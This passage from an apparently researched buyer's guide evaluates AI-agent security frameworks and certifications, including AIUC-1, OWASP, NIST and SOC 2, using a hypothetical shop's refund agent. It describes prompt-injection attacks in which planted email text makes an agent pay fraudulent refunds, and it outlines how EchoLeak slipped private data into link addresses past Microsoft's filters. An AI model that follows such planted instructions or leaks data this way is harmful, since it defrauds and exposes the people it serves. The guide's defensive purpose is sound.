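Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated. Kvist replies that those agencies had nothing to lose financially when their ratings proved wrong, whereas AIUC loses money if certified agents cause large insurance claims. Reinsurance News reports that AIUC also ties the price and availability of insurance to audit results. A lenient audit would therefore lead AIUC to insure dangerous agents too cheaply.

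This is a serious reply, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Dattani said AIUC would operate as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, who pay the claims. AIUC's income depends on whether the policies make a profit, so large claims would reduce or eliminate it. Mindgard names Beazley as one of the insurers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC earns $100,000 a year for certifying an agent and $150,000 in commission for insuring it. The vendor is careless, and its agent has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million claim, which would wipe out the commission.

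| | Loss if the claim happens | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $10,000,000 | $500,000 |
| AIUC | $150,000 | $7,500 |

On these figures, AIUC would lose far more by turning the vendor away than by certifying it. However, they leave out AIUC's future business, which may be the best part of its reply. Kvist said that after large losses, insurers would refuse to work with AIUC and it would go out of business. The insurers also have their own money at stake, which gives them good reason to check AIUC's work. But large claims can take years to appear, and a young company is under pressure to grow in the meantime. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that AIUC has raised $40 million, and its investors will presumably expect many more customers.

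The reply is weaker still when a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance. If that vendor's agent pays out $1 million in fraudulent refunds, AIUC's reputation suffers, but it faces no insurance claim. Policy limits also weaken the incentive. An insurer with a $5 million limit loses no more from a $50 million disaster than from a $5 million one, so it has little financial reason to prepare for the worst cases.

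Even a well-insured vendor may not be able to compensate the shop. Reinsurance News describes AIUC's product as liability cover for AI vendors and their customers. Liability insurance generally pays when somebody has a valid claim against the insured company. If fifty fraudulent refunds cost the shop $10,000, it would have to show that the vendor was responsible, and many software contracts limit what a vendor owes. Even then, the insurer would pay nothing if the policy had a $25,000 deductible. The shop can check whether the policy covers money that the agent pays to the wrong person.

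Its own insurance may not help either. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage.

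AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and said that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also warned that relying on a few assurance companies or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". AIUC-1 carries this risk because the same company tests every certified agent. If that company's test attacks miss a common weakness, they could miss it in every agent.

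Level 1 is the safer rating for a certified agent's independent validation, based on the auditor's review of the evidence. The attack tests would justify level 2, except that AIUC has a stake in the result. A vendor could reach level 2 by having a laboratory with no role in the repairs or the insurance repeat the payment attacks. The framework as a whole is at level 0 because AIUC cites no evidence in its response that certified agents suffer fewer successful attacks than others.

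### ISO/IEC 42001, STAR for AI and SOC 2

Vendors often present other certificates and reports alongside or instead of AIUC-1. Most cover the company and its controls, so they can't show how the agent behaves under attack.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who does the assessment | How long it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Controls and behaviour of particular agents | AIUC and an auditor it has accredited | 12 months, with quarterly tests |
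| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | A certification body, preferably an accredited one | Normally three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
| STAR for AI | Controls for AI systems, from the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix | The vendor or an outside assessor, depending on the level | Depends on the level |
| SOC 2 | The company's controls over security and related matters | An independent accounting firm | The date or period stated in the report |

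The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the two stages of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. In the first, which usually lasts one or two days, the auditor reads documents and meets the people responsible. The second typically follows four to twelve weeks later and tests whether the management system works in practice. For the refund agent, the auditor might check that the vendor assessed the risks before giving the agent a new tool, but wouldn't need to test the agent with malicious emails.

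ISO/IEC 42001 has the best supervision of the four, because recognised authorities oversee its accredited certifiers, as the Cloud Security Alliance explains. ISO (2025) has also published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with extra requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management. A buyer can therefore trust an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more than an AIUC-1 certificate, but it certifies something less useful. It shows that the vendor manages AI in an organised way, which makes someone more likely to notice and fix a problem with the agent.

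STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme, and it is based on a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. The guidance for auditors depends on the company's role. *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, for instance, tells auditors to check whether the provider keeps a list of the laws it must follow and has security certificates such as ISO 27001 or a SOC 2 report, so an assessment can rely partly on other assessments. A buyer first needs to know whether an outsider checked the vendor's answers or the vendor only answered the questions itself, which would be level 0 for independent validation.

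The matrix can also help the shop examine its own part in keeping the agent safe. A vendor's certificate won't show, for example, whether the shop has stopped its clerks from sharing the agent's password. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* includes questions about how a customer assesses its AI suppliers and whether it monitors configuration, staff training and incident logs.

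A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, not a certificate, although vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a stated period, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. If that period ended in June, the report is not evidence about an agent the vendor launched in August.

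SOC 2 controls still matter for an agent, because an attacker who can log in to the vendor's servers doesn't need prompt injection. But Zeltser points out that a SOC 2 report doesn't cover the risks specific to agents, so a vendor can have a perfect report and still sell an agent that gives a refund to anyone who asks.

### How to read a certificate

The most important part of a certificate is its scope. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor has considerable freedom over what to submit. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July, but the requirements it sent with the proposal don't contain one.

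Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced a certificate for its "Field Agents". This is better than a claim that the whole company is certified, but a buyer would still want to know which agents, models and tools the assessors examined. Fieldguide's own site rightly warns that a vendor could certify a general-purpose chatbot and leave the agent that does the customer's work untested.

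The shop could check its vendor's certificate and report against this list:

| Detail | A useful answer | A reason to ask more |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | "Refund agent, version 4.2" | "Our AI platform" |
| Tools | "Order lookup, and refunds of up to $200" | The agent can now also change delivery addresses |
| Model version | The exact version that the assessors tested | "The latest model" |
| Data flows | "Reads customers' emails, attachments and order records" | The tests used only typed chat messages |
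| Exceptions | A list of open problems and of the optional controls the vendor left out | "None", with no report to support it |
| Latest retest | The date, the number of payment attacks and how many succeeded | Only the date of the yearly audit |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. Typed chat messages test only direct attacks, so even if the agent passed, the shop would know little about what happens when the agent opens an attachment.

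The certificate should also state the version of the standard, because AIUC updates it every quarter. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many for voice agents. A certificate from late 2025 can still be valid without covering any of those changes.

AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is a good model for how a certificate should state its limits. AIUC suggests that an assurance record identify the exact configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, any open findings and the changes that require a new assessment. A certificate with all of this and an expiry date would reach level 3, while one with only a company name, a logo and an expiry date would reach level 1 at best.

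A buyer with enough bargaining power could request a certificate for its own installation. Kvist said AIUC was experimenting with tests of specific deployments, using the customer's policies and environment. For the shop, AIUC would test the refund agent with the shop's returns policy, payment limits and order database. The tested system would be much closer to the product the shop is buying, though the tests would cost more and AIUC would still run them.

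### When the product changes

A certificate can be valid and up to date on its retests even though the product has changed since it was last tested. Suppose AIUC certifies version 4.2 of the refund agent on 1 March, and the agent passes its quarterly retest on 1 June. On 10 June the vendor replaces the underlying model. The next retest isn't until 1 September, so for 83 days the shop could be using an agent that no outside tester has attacked, under a certificate that is still valid.

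AIUC-1 requires the vendor to check such changes itself. Under requirement E004, the vendor must decide which changes need formal approval, including the choice of model, significant changes to the prompt and the removal of safeguards. Someone at the vendor must approve each one, and C002 requires internal testing before the change goes live. Neither requirement calls for an outside test before customers receive the new version.

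Smaller changes may not need approval. AIUC's example of a significant change is one that moves performance on tests by 10% in either direction. If a small edit to the prompt reduced the share of attacks the agent resists from 99.5% to 95%, measured performance would fall by less than 5%, so the vendor could treat the edit as minor. But the attack success rate would rise from 0.5% to 5%, which means ten times as many fraudulent refunds.

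A new model will often resist attacks better than the old one, as Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggest. But it might also interpret the shop's returns policy differently, or use the refund tool when the old model would have asked a clerk. Waiting for the next retest isn't a good way to discover these changes, and refusing every update would leave the shop with an outdated model.

AIUC's advice to financial institutions is stricter than E004 and lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, tool, data source, permission or approval threshold. AIUC generally favours retesting only what the change could affect, which keeps the cost reasonable. For example, a model change would require new attack tests, but probably not another review of the vendor's data-retention policy.

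The shop's contract can require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, prompt, tools, permissions or safeguards, and to keep the old version available while the shop tests the new one. The shop would then resend its 200 emails and repeat its direct requests to the payment service. If any test order that doesn't qualify for a refund gets one, the shop would keep using the old version until the vendor fixes the problem, even if the certificate hasn't expired.

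## Field records: incidents, insurance and earlier security seals

No public data show that any framework or certificate has reduced losses from AI agents. Nobody seems to have published insurance claims for certified and uncertified agents, or compared incidents at companies that do and don't follow a framework. Attack experiments measure how often an agent fails in a test, but only field records (real incidents, losses and claims) can show what criminals steal.

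The field records of older security seals are mixed. Websites that carried a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it. Organisations with a UK security certificate make far fewer insurance claims than others, though probably not only because of the certificate.

### Why nobody has made the comparison for agents

A useful comparison of certified and uncertified agents needs a large sample. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of uncertified agents cause a serious loss each year and that certification halves this to 2.5%. A researcher would have to follow about 900 agents of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AIUC launched only in 2025, so certified agents have had little time to build a record.

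The losses are also hard to count. If the shop's refund agent uses its own valid login to pay the wrong person, the shop may record the payment as customer fraud or a clerk's mistake. Insurers know which claims they have paid, but they have little reason to share the details with competitors. OWASP used incident reports to help rank the risks in the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, but those reports don't give a loss rate.

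If a vendor claims that its certificate "cuts incidents by 60%", the buyer should ask which agents the vendor compared, over what period, and who counted the incidents.

### The email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw, EchoLeak, that let an attacker steal data by sending a single email. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to click on anything.

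Willison (2025) describes a general pattern in which planted text makes the model look up private data and put it into the address of a link. When the user's software opens the link, the data goes to the attacker's server. Similar attacks on other products had relied on the user to click. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions and a safeguard that removed links, but EchoLeak got past both.

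Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) rates the severity of the EchoLeak flaw at 9.3 out of 10. It also reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and that there was no evidence of real attacks. The weakness was real, but there are no known losses that a framework could have prevented.

According to Willison, the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the attack. For example, Microsoft could have prevented Copilot from using outsiders' emails in any answer that also used private documents, although this would have made it less useful. A list of approved web addresses would have been a weaker control, because an attacker may be able to send data through an approved site.

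Few frameworks of the time dealt with this. OWASP didn't publish its list for agents until 11 months after Aim Labs reported the flaw. Its older list for language models covered prompt injection but set no requirements. NIST's SP 800-53 already had a relevant control, AC-4, which covers the flow of information within and between systems. But AC-4 lets each organisation decide which flows to allow, so a company could have satisfied it without considering Copilot.

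The refund agent also combines all three ingredients, since it reads strangers' emails, searches the order database and sends replies. The shop can't stop it from replying to customers, but the order lookup could return only orders under the sender's address, and the email system could send the reply only to that address and remove any links. An attacker who planted an instruction in an email could then steal very little.

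### The tampered LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM is a gateway, software that gives developers one connection to more than 100 models. It isn't an agent, but an agent may depend on it for every model call. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM reported that two malicious versions of its software appeared on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, on 24 March 2026. They collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to an outside address.

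PyPI blocked the malicious versions after about 40 minutes. A week later, LiteLLM had about 3.5 million downloads in a day. At that rate, 40 minutes would bring about 97,000 downloads, though many of those could be of older, clean versions. The quick discovery was partly luck, because a bug in the malware caused a crash that led a researcher at the company FutureSearch to find it. Better-written malware might have stayed available for much longer.

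The attack came through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. LiteLLM named three factors that made the damage worse. OWASP's list for agents, published three months earlier, contained related advice on each.

| What made the damage worse | Control that would have helped | Closest OWASP safeguard against tool misuse |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM hadn't fixed which version of Trivy it used | Accept only one exact version | Fix the name and version of each tool |
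| It kept permanent publishing credentials in environment variables, which are settings that programs can read | Use credentials that soon expire | Issue temporary credentials |
| It used a shared environment for building software | Keep the scanner away from the publishing system | Run tools in isolation |

But OWASP wrote this advice about the tools an agent uses, and Trivy was a tool the developer used. A vendor could have followed every safeguard for its agent and still left its own build system exposed. Locking Trivy to one version might not have been enough either. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, said the attacker had also hijacked some of the labels that identify its code. LiteLLM would have needed to check a digital fingerprint of the code as well as its label.

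LiteLLM's website said the company was certified to SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. SOC 2 includes a criterion on managing vendors, so a SOC 2 report could cover the area where the failure occurred. Still, one breach at a certified company is weak evidence about whether certification works, and so is one year without a breach.

The refund agent's vendor could have been affected without anyone attacking it directly. The company's hosted service and official Docker image (a ready-made package of the software) were safe, so the shop should ask which version the vendor was using on 24 March and how the vendor had installed it.

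### Hindsight

Once an attack is public, it is easy to find a control that would have stopped it. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and OWASP's AISVS has 191, so almost any incident will match at least one. A framework's author can then present the match as proof that the framework works. The match is even weaker evidence if the author wrote the requirement after the incident.

Buyers can ask, more strictly, whether a vendor that met every requirement could still have suffered the attack. An auditor who checked Copilot for a prompt injection filter in January 2025 would have found one, but EchoLeak would still have worked.

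A fair test would start with a dated copy of the framework. Outsiders would then take the next 20 incidents, including any that the framework's author would rather ignore, and answer the stricter question for each. The test would still miss attacks that a control stopped, because companies rarely publish those. It would also not measure how much useful work the framework rules out. A framework that bans connecting agents to email would have prevented EchoLeak, but it would also have prevented the shop from using its refund agent.

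### The allegations about Delve

LiteLLM's certificates also attracted attention because of Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits. Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work, according to a TechCrunch report cited by TechInformed. Delve was already the subject of a public dispute, but no published explanation of the LiteLLM breach attributes it to Delve's work.

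The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, describes the dispute in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). An anonymous writer claiming to be a former client alleged that Delve had produced fake compliance reports and presented foreign "certification mills" as US-based auditors. Delve's founders deny this. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

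Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors issue all final reports and that customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. It describes Delve's templates, including those for board minutes, as starting points, not evidence. Two weeks later, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation that interacts with auditors' work. He also said that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen company data and used it in a smear campaign.

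LiteLLM decided to redo its certification work. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would use a different platform and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since issued an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report.

A buyer can learn from the dispute without deciding who is right. Delve says its customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. That can be innocent, since companies normally write the description of their own systems in a SOC 2 report, but the test results should come from the auditor alone.

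Delve also argues that reports look alike because companies use standard sets of controls. This is a reasonable explanation for similar lists of controls, but much less so for similar results, because two companies will rarely have the same samples, dates and exceptions. The shop should read the results in its vendor's report, look up the audit firm independently and ask the firm to confirm that it issued the report.

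### Websites with the TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. It used data from the company SiteAdvisor on about 529,000 popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

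| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Edelman explains this as adverse selection. Dishonest sites have a lot to gain from looking honest, so they are keen to apply, and a lax check lets them in. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy)

A seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. The reverse was true of TRUSTe's seal, which about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

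The difference remained after Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and whether they were commercial, and also among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But those tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules. A site could send users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal, so Edelman was judging sites by what visitors probably thought the seal meant. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

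TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because Edelman compared certified sites with other sites rather than with their own earlier behaviour. The process may have improved each site while attracting sites that were worse than average to begin with.

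Edelman also found that TRUSTe's membership seemed to get worse. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. He had only recent test results, so he assumed that sites hadn't changed their behaviour. If the pattern holds for agents, the first vendors to get a new certificate may be unusually careful, and their good record will be weak evidence about vendors that join later.

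A rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, or about 1%. With so few sites, the difference from uncertified ones wasn't statistically significant. Edelman reports that BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own answers. The extra work left BBBOnLine with a backlog of applications and few members, and it eventually closed the seal to new applicants.

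### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for basic computer security. It covers five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection from malware and security updates. At the basic level, an organisation answers questions and a certifier reviews the answers. At the "Plus" level, an independent assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

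The best-known evidence for the scheme comes from insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the government, reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* quotes a minister giving a more recent figure of 92%.

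This is better evidence than most security certificates have, and nothing like it exists for agents. But organisations weren't assigned to the two groups at random. The Record points out that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate, and they may have been more careful from the start. Pye Tait Consulting make a similar point about the scheme's users, and they don't mention adjusting for this difference when they present the 80% figure.

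Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose certification does nothing, and careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year while careless ones have a 10% chance.

| | Careful | Careless | Average chance of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified companies | 95% | 5% | 1.45% |
| Uncertified companies | 20% | 80% | 8.2% |

In this example, certified companies make 82% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect. But the example makes the extreme assumptions that careless companies are ten times as likely to make a claim as careful ones, and that hardly any careless companies are certified. In reality, selection probably explains part of the gap and the controls explain the rest.

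Two other findings suggest that the effect is real. A 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, cited by Pye Tait Consulting, found that the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested. In Pye Tait's own survey, 35% of users said they first got the certificate mainly because government contracts required it, so concern for security alone doesn't explain why they got certified. Companies that win government contracts may still differ from others, and comparing organisations' insurance claims before and after certification would be a stronger test.

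Users' opinions, including the customer testimonials on a vendor's website, are much less informative than a count of losses. Most users were confident that the controls protected them, but organisations that had never had the certificate were also confident about their security. When Pye Tait Consulting asked users who managed their suppliers' risks through the scheme whether incidents had fallen, 8% said yes, 35% said no and 57% couldn't tell.

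Some of this should transfer to agents. Cyber Essentials sets specific controls against common attacks and doesn't promise protection from advanced, targeted ones. Spending limits and separate accounts for agents are similar controls, and insurers could compare insurance claims from companies with and without them. The result is less relevant to a claim that an agent "resists prompt injection", because attackers can change their wording much faster than they can get through a properly configured firewall.

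### When a seal is worth trusting

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year, so it earned money only when it approved an applicant. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that turned mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate those securities and could take their business elsewhere. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later lost much of their value.

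But BBBOnLine also charged its members, up to $7,000 a year, and it appears to have checked them more carefully. Payment by applicants puts pressure on a certifier, but it doesn't make the seal worthless, and the same applies to AIUC-1. If a buyer pays for its own attack test, that test isn't subject to this pressure.

**Whether failures become public.** TRUSTe published reports on complaints, but according to Edelman it didn't update them between June 2004 and spring 2006. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. An agent certifier has a better reason for secrecy, because details of a successful attack could help criminals. It could still safely publish how many agents applied, failed, missed a retest or lost their certificate.

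TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2015), alleged that it also skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. Cyber Essentials certificates lapse after a year unless the organisation renews them, so the certifier doesn't have to take action against a paying customer. Certificates for agents need shorter limits because a missed retest could leave an entirely new model unchecked, which is a bigger change than a website revising its privacy policy.

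**Who bears the losses**

TRUSTe's terms told visitors not to rely on its seal, and BBBOnLine's terms disclaimed liability. When credit ratings proved wrong, investors bore most of the direct losses, and Edelman notes that attempts to hold rating agencies liable have had mixed results. Cyber Essentials includes £25,000 of insurance for eligible smaller organisations, so an insurer loses money when the controls fail, although the certifier may not. AIUC has more at stake than TRUSTe did because it earns money from insurance.

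The shop can create a similar incentive in its contract. Edelman discusses guarantees as a remedy for markets in which buyers can't judge quality. He doubts that certifiers will offer them voluntarily, but the vendor might. The shop could ask the vendor to repay undeserved refunds caused by prompt injection, up to $10,000 a year, which would cover fifty refunds of $200. A vendor that believes its own test results should expect to repay very little.

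## A worked assessment of one vendor's claims

Suppose the refund agent's vendor says on its website that the agent is "aligned with OWASP", "follows NIST", is "threat-modelled with MAESTRO" and is "AIUC-1 certified", and that the company is "SOC 2 audited". These claims are typical, and all five could be true of an agent that pays fraudulent refunds. The shop can learn a lot by asking for the documents behind them, but it will still need to run a short test of its own and have a contract that covers changes to the product.

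### What to ask about each claim

| Claim | What it asserts, at most | Document to request | An answer that should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aligned with OWASP" | The vendor has considered ten risks and done something about those that apply | A list of those risks, with the control, its settings and the latest test result for each | "We cover all ten" |
| "Follows NIST" | The vendor has compared its agent with voluntary guidance, probably a draft | The comparison, with the NIST document's date and the outcomes the agent doesn't meet | "We meet the NIST agent overlay", which NIST hasn't published |
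| "Threat-modelled with MAESTRO" | Someone looked for threats in seven layers | The finished threat model for the version on sale | A threat model with no accepted threats, or one for a typical agent |
| "AIUC-1 certified" | AIUC attacked a particular agent, and an auditor reviewed the evidence | The full report and the latest quarterly retest | "We only share the certificate" |
| "SOC 2 audited" | An accounting firm gave an opinion on the company's controls | The full report, including the auditor's tests and any exceptions | "Our SOC 2 report covers prompt injection" |

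The last answer is probably wrong for now. The AICPA, which governs SOC 2, is consulting on new criteria that mention prompt manipulation, data poisoning and model monitoring, as Umesh reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026). Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027, but auditors may adopt them earlier.

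The vendor might also say that it will soon have the joint certificate from the AICPA and AIUC. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certificate as a combination of the two existing schemes. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it is still in pilot and should launch fully in early 2027. A buyer offered this certificate should ask for the evidence from both schemes.

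The shop should also check that the documents are genuine. The Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR Registry, so the shop can look for the vendor there. It should read the whole SOC 2 report. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, Delve's anonymous accusers alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. Delve disputes the accusations, but a buyer who saw only a badge could not have noticed such a pattern. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if a certification is flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on it.

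### How the frameworks compare

The ratings below apply to the frameworks themselves, regardless of what the vendor has done with them. A framework that falls between two levels gets the lower one.

| Framework | Testability | Independent validation | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | 2: a technician can test most safeguards against tool misuse, but OWASP sets no numbers | 1: outsiders reviewed the text and tested nothing | 1: OWASP calls it a starting point, which is only a general warning |
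| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | 2: auditors can check each requirement, but some let the company choose the figure | 0: it helps to confirm that a safeguard is present, not that it stops attackers | 2: it has a version number, and OWASP lists what it isn't for |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | 2: a technician can check details such as whether the agent has its own account | 1: the public commented on it, but comments aren't tests | 2: it has a date, a defined scope and a warning that it will change |
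| NIST SP 800-53, with SP 800-53A | 2: the procedures include tests, which the assessor chooses | 1: NIST drafts in public, but nobody has measured the effect on agents | 2: it has a dated revision, and each assessment covers one system |
| MAESTRO | 1: an assessor can only form an opinion of the finished threat model | 1: outsiders have used it, but not measured what it misses | 1: the seven layers suggest its scope, but it lists no known failures |
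| Cisco's framework | 0: it describes attacks and sets no requirements for products | 0: the evidence comes from Cisco | 2: it has a date, and Cisco admits that the controls are incomplete |
| Google's SAIF 2.0 | 2: most safeguards are testable once the buyer sets a pass mark | 0: the evidence comes from Google | 2: it has a version number, and Google explains where each type of defence is weak |
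| AWS's matrix | 1: expiring approvals are testable, but "self-healing security" is not | 0: the evidence comes from AWS | 1: it contains only general warnings |
| AIUC-1 | 2: it requires attack tests but publishes no pass mark | 0: AIUC cites no evidence that certified agents suffer fewer successful attacks | 1: certificates expire, but the standard doesn't define "AI agent" |
| SOC 2 | 2: the auditor tests controls that the company has designed | 1: the AICPA invites public comment, but nobody has measured the effect on agents | 2: reports give their scope, period and exceptions, but no expiry date |

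No framework reaches level 3 on any test, and none scores above level 1 on independent validation. The shop can still use the OWASP list as a good source of questions for vendors, and AISVS and SP 800-53 for contract wording. But the frameworks that vendors cite aren't a good reason for the shop to prefer one vendor over another.

### What the vendor sends

Suppose the vendor is fairly cooperative and sends something to support every claim. It now sells version 4.3 of the agent, which has used a new model since October, but all the documents about the agent describe version 4.2.

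| What arrives | Testability | Independent validation | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet with a product feature next to each OWASP risk | 1: it gives no settings or results | 0: the vendor filled it in | 0: it admits no gaps |
| A comparison with NIST's December 2025 draft, showing nine outcomes the agent doesn't meet | 1: most answers are descriptions | 0: the vendor wrote it | 2: it gives the version and the gaps, but no expiry date |
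| A MAESTRO threat model from March, with 20 threats, two of them accepted | 2: it includes rules a technician can try, such as "no refund without a return in the warehouse system" | 0: the vendor's own team did the work | 2: it gives the version and the accepted threats, but no expiry date |
| An AIUC-1 certificate and report, and a September retest in which 100 payment attacks all failed | 2: the report describes the attacks but gives no pass mark | 1: an auditor reviewed the evidence, but AIUC ran the attacks and has a stake in the result | 3: it gives the version, tools, expiry date and one open problem |
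| A SOC 2 Type 2 report on the vendor's servers | 2: the auditor chose how to test each control | 2: an accounting firm ran tests that outsiders can't repeat | 2: it gives the scope, period and exceptions |

The SOC 2 report has the best independent validation, but it covers the servers. The AIUC-1 retest is the only document that directly addresses the shop's main question, which is whether someone can get an undeserved refund by sending an email. But AIUC ran the retest before the vendor changed the model.

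The threat model is also out of date, because the vendor has since given the agent a tool for changing delivery addresses. The shop should ask for an update. It should also ask for the results of the December retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

### Why an average is misleading

It is tempting to turn each row into one number. Suppose a rival vendor publishes 200 test emails with a pass mark (level 3 for testability) and gives an exact account of the agent's known failures (level 3 for stated limits), but only its own engineers have run the test (level 0 for independent validation). Its average is

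(3 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 2

The SOC 2 report's ratings of 2, 2 and 2 also average 2, as do the AIUC-1 evidence's ratings of 2, 1 and 3. All three therefore look equally good, although nobody outside the rival company has checked its result, and the SOC 2 report isn't about the agent at all.

A vendor can also raise its average just by writing better documents. The NIST comparison scores 1, 0 and 2, which averages 1. If the vendor added a precise test for each outcome and an expiry date, the scores would rise to 3, 0 and 3, and the average would double to 2 without anyone testing the agent.

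A minimum for each test works better. For any claim about payments, the shop might require at least level 2 on all three. None of the vendor's evidence about the agent meets that standard, because it never scores above level 1 on independent validation. The shop therefore knows it still needs an attack test of version 4.3 by someone with no stake in the result.

### What existing buyers' guidance offers

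Several organisations publish checklists that could help the shop prepare, though mostly with its own side of the work. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, published *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* in 2026. It contains a set of controls, a secure-by-default checklist, and a guide to classifying and handling data. The data guide might help the shop decide which parts of an order record the agent needs to see. The Center for Internet Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* explains how to apply the center's general security controls to agents.

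More than 30 chief information security officers met weekly in early 2026 to write another toolkit, as Damore reports in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (2026). The public part, CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026), sets out a 90-day plan. In the first month, a company lists its agents and sorts them by risk. In the second, it sets rules for logging and access and begins controlled pilots. In the third, it approves the first agents for real use. The toolkit also lists eight questions for executives, including "How do we know agents are behaving as intended?"

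The question is excellent, but the public toolkit contains no test that would answer it, and no pass marks or contract terms. The vendor scorecard and the "kill switch" framework, probably the parts a buyer would want most, are available only to subscribers.

Government purchasing rules don't fill the gap. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, published a draft clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It covers AI systems in general, not agents specifically. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean for Your GSA* (2026) lists six core obligations for contractors, starting with disclosure of the AI systems they use. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, the clause would also let the government assess those systems for bias and ideological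 neutrality without warning. An agent could pass such an assessment and still follow hidden instructions to send money. GSA later delayed the rollout and extended the comment period to 3 April, as *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports.

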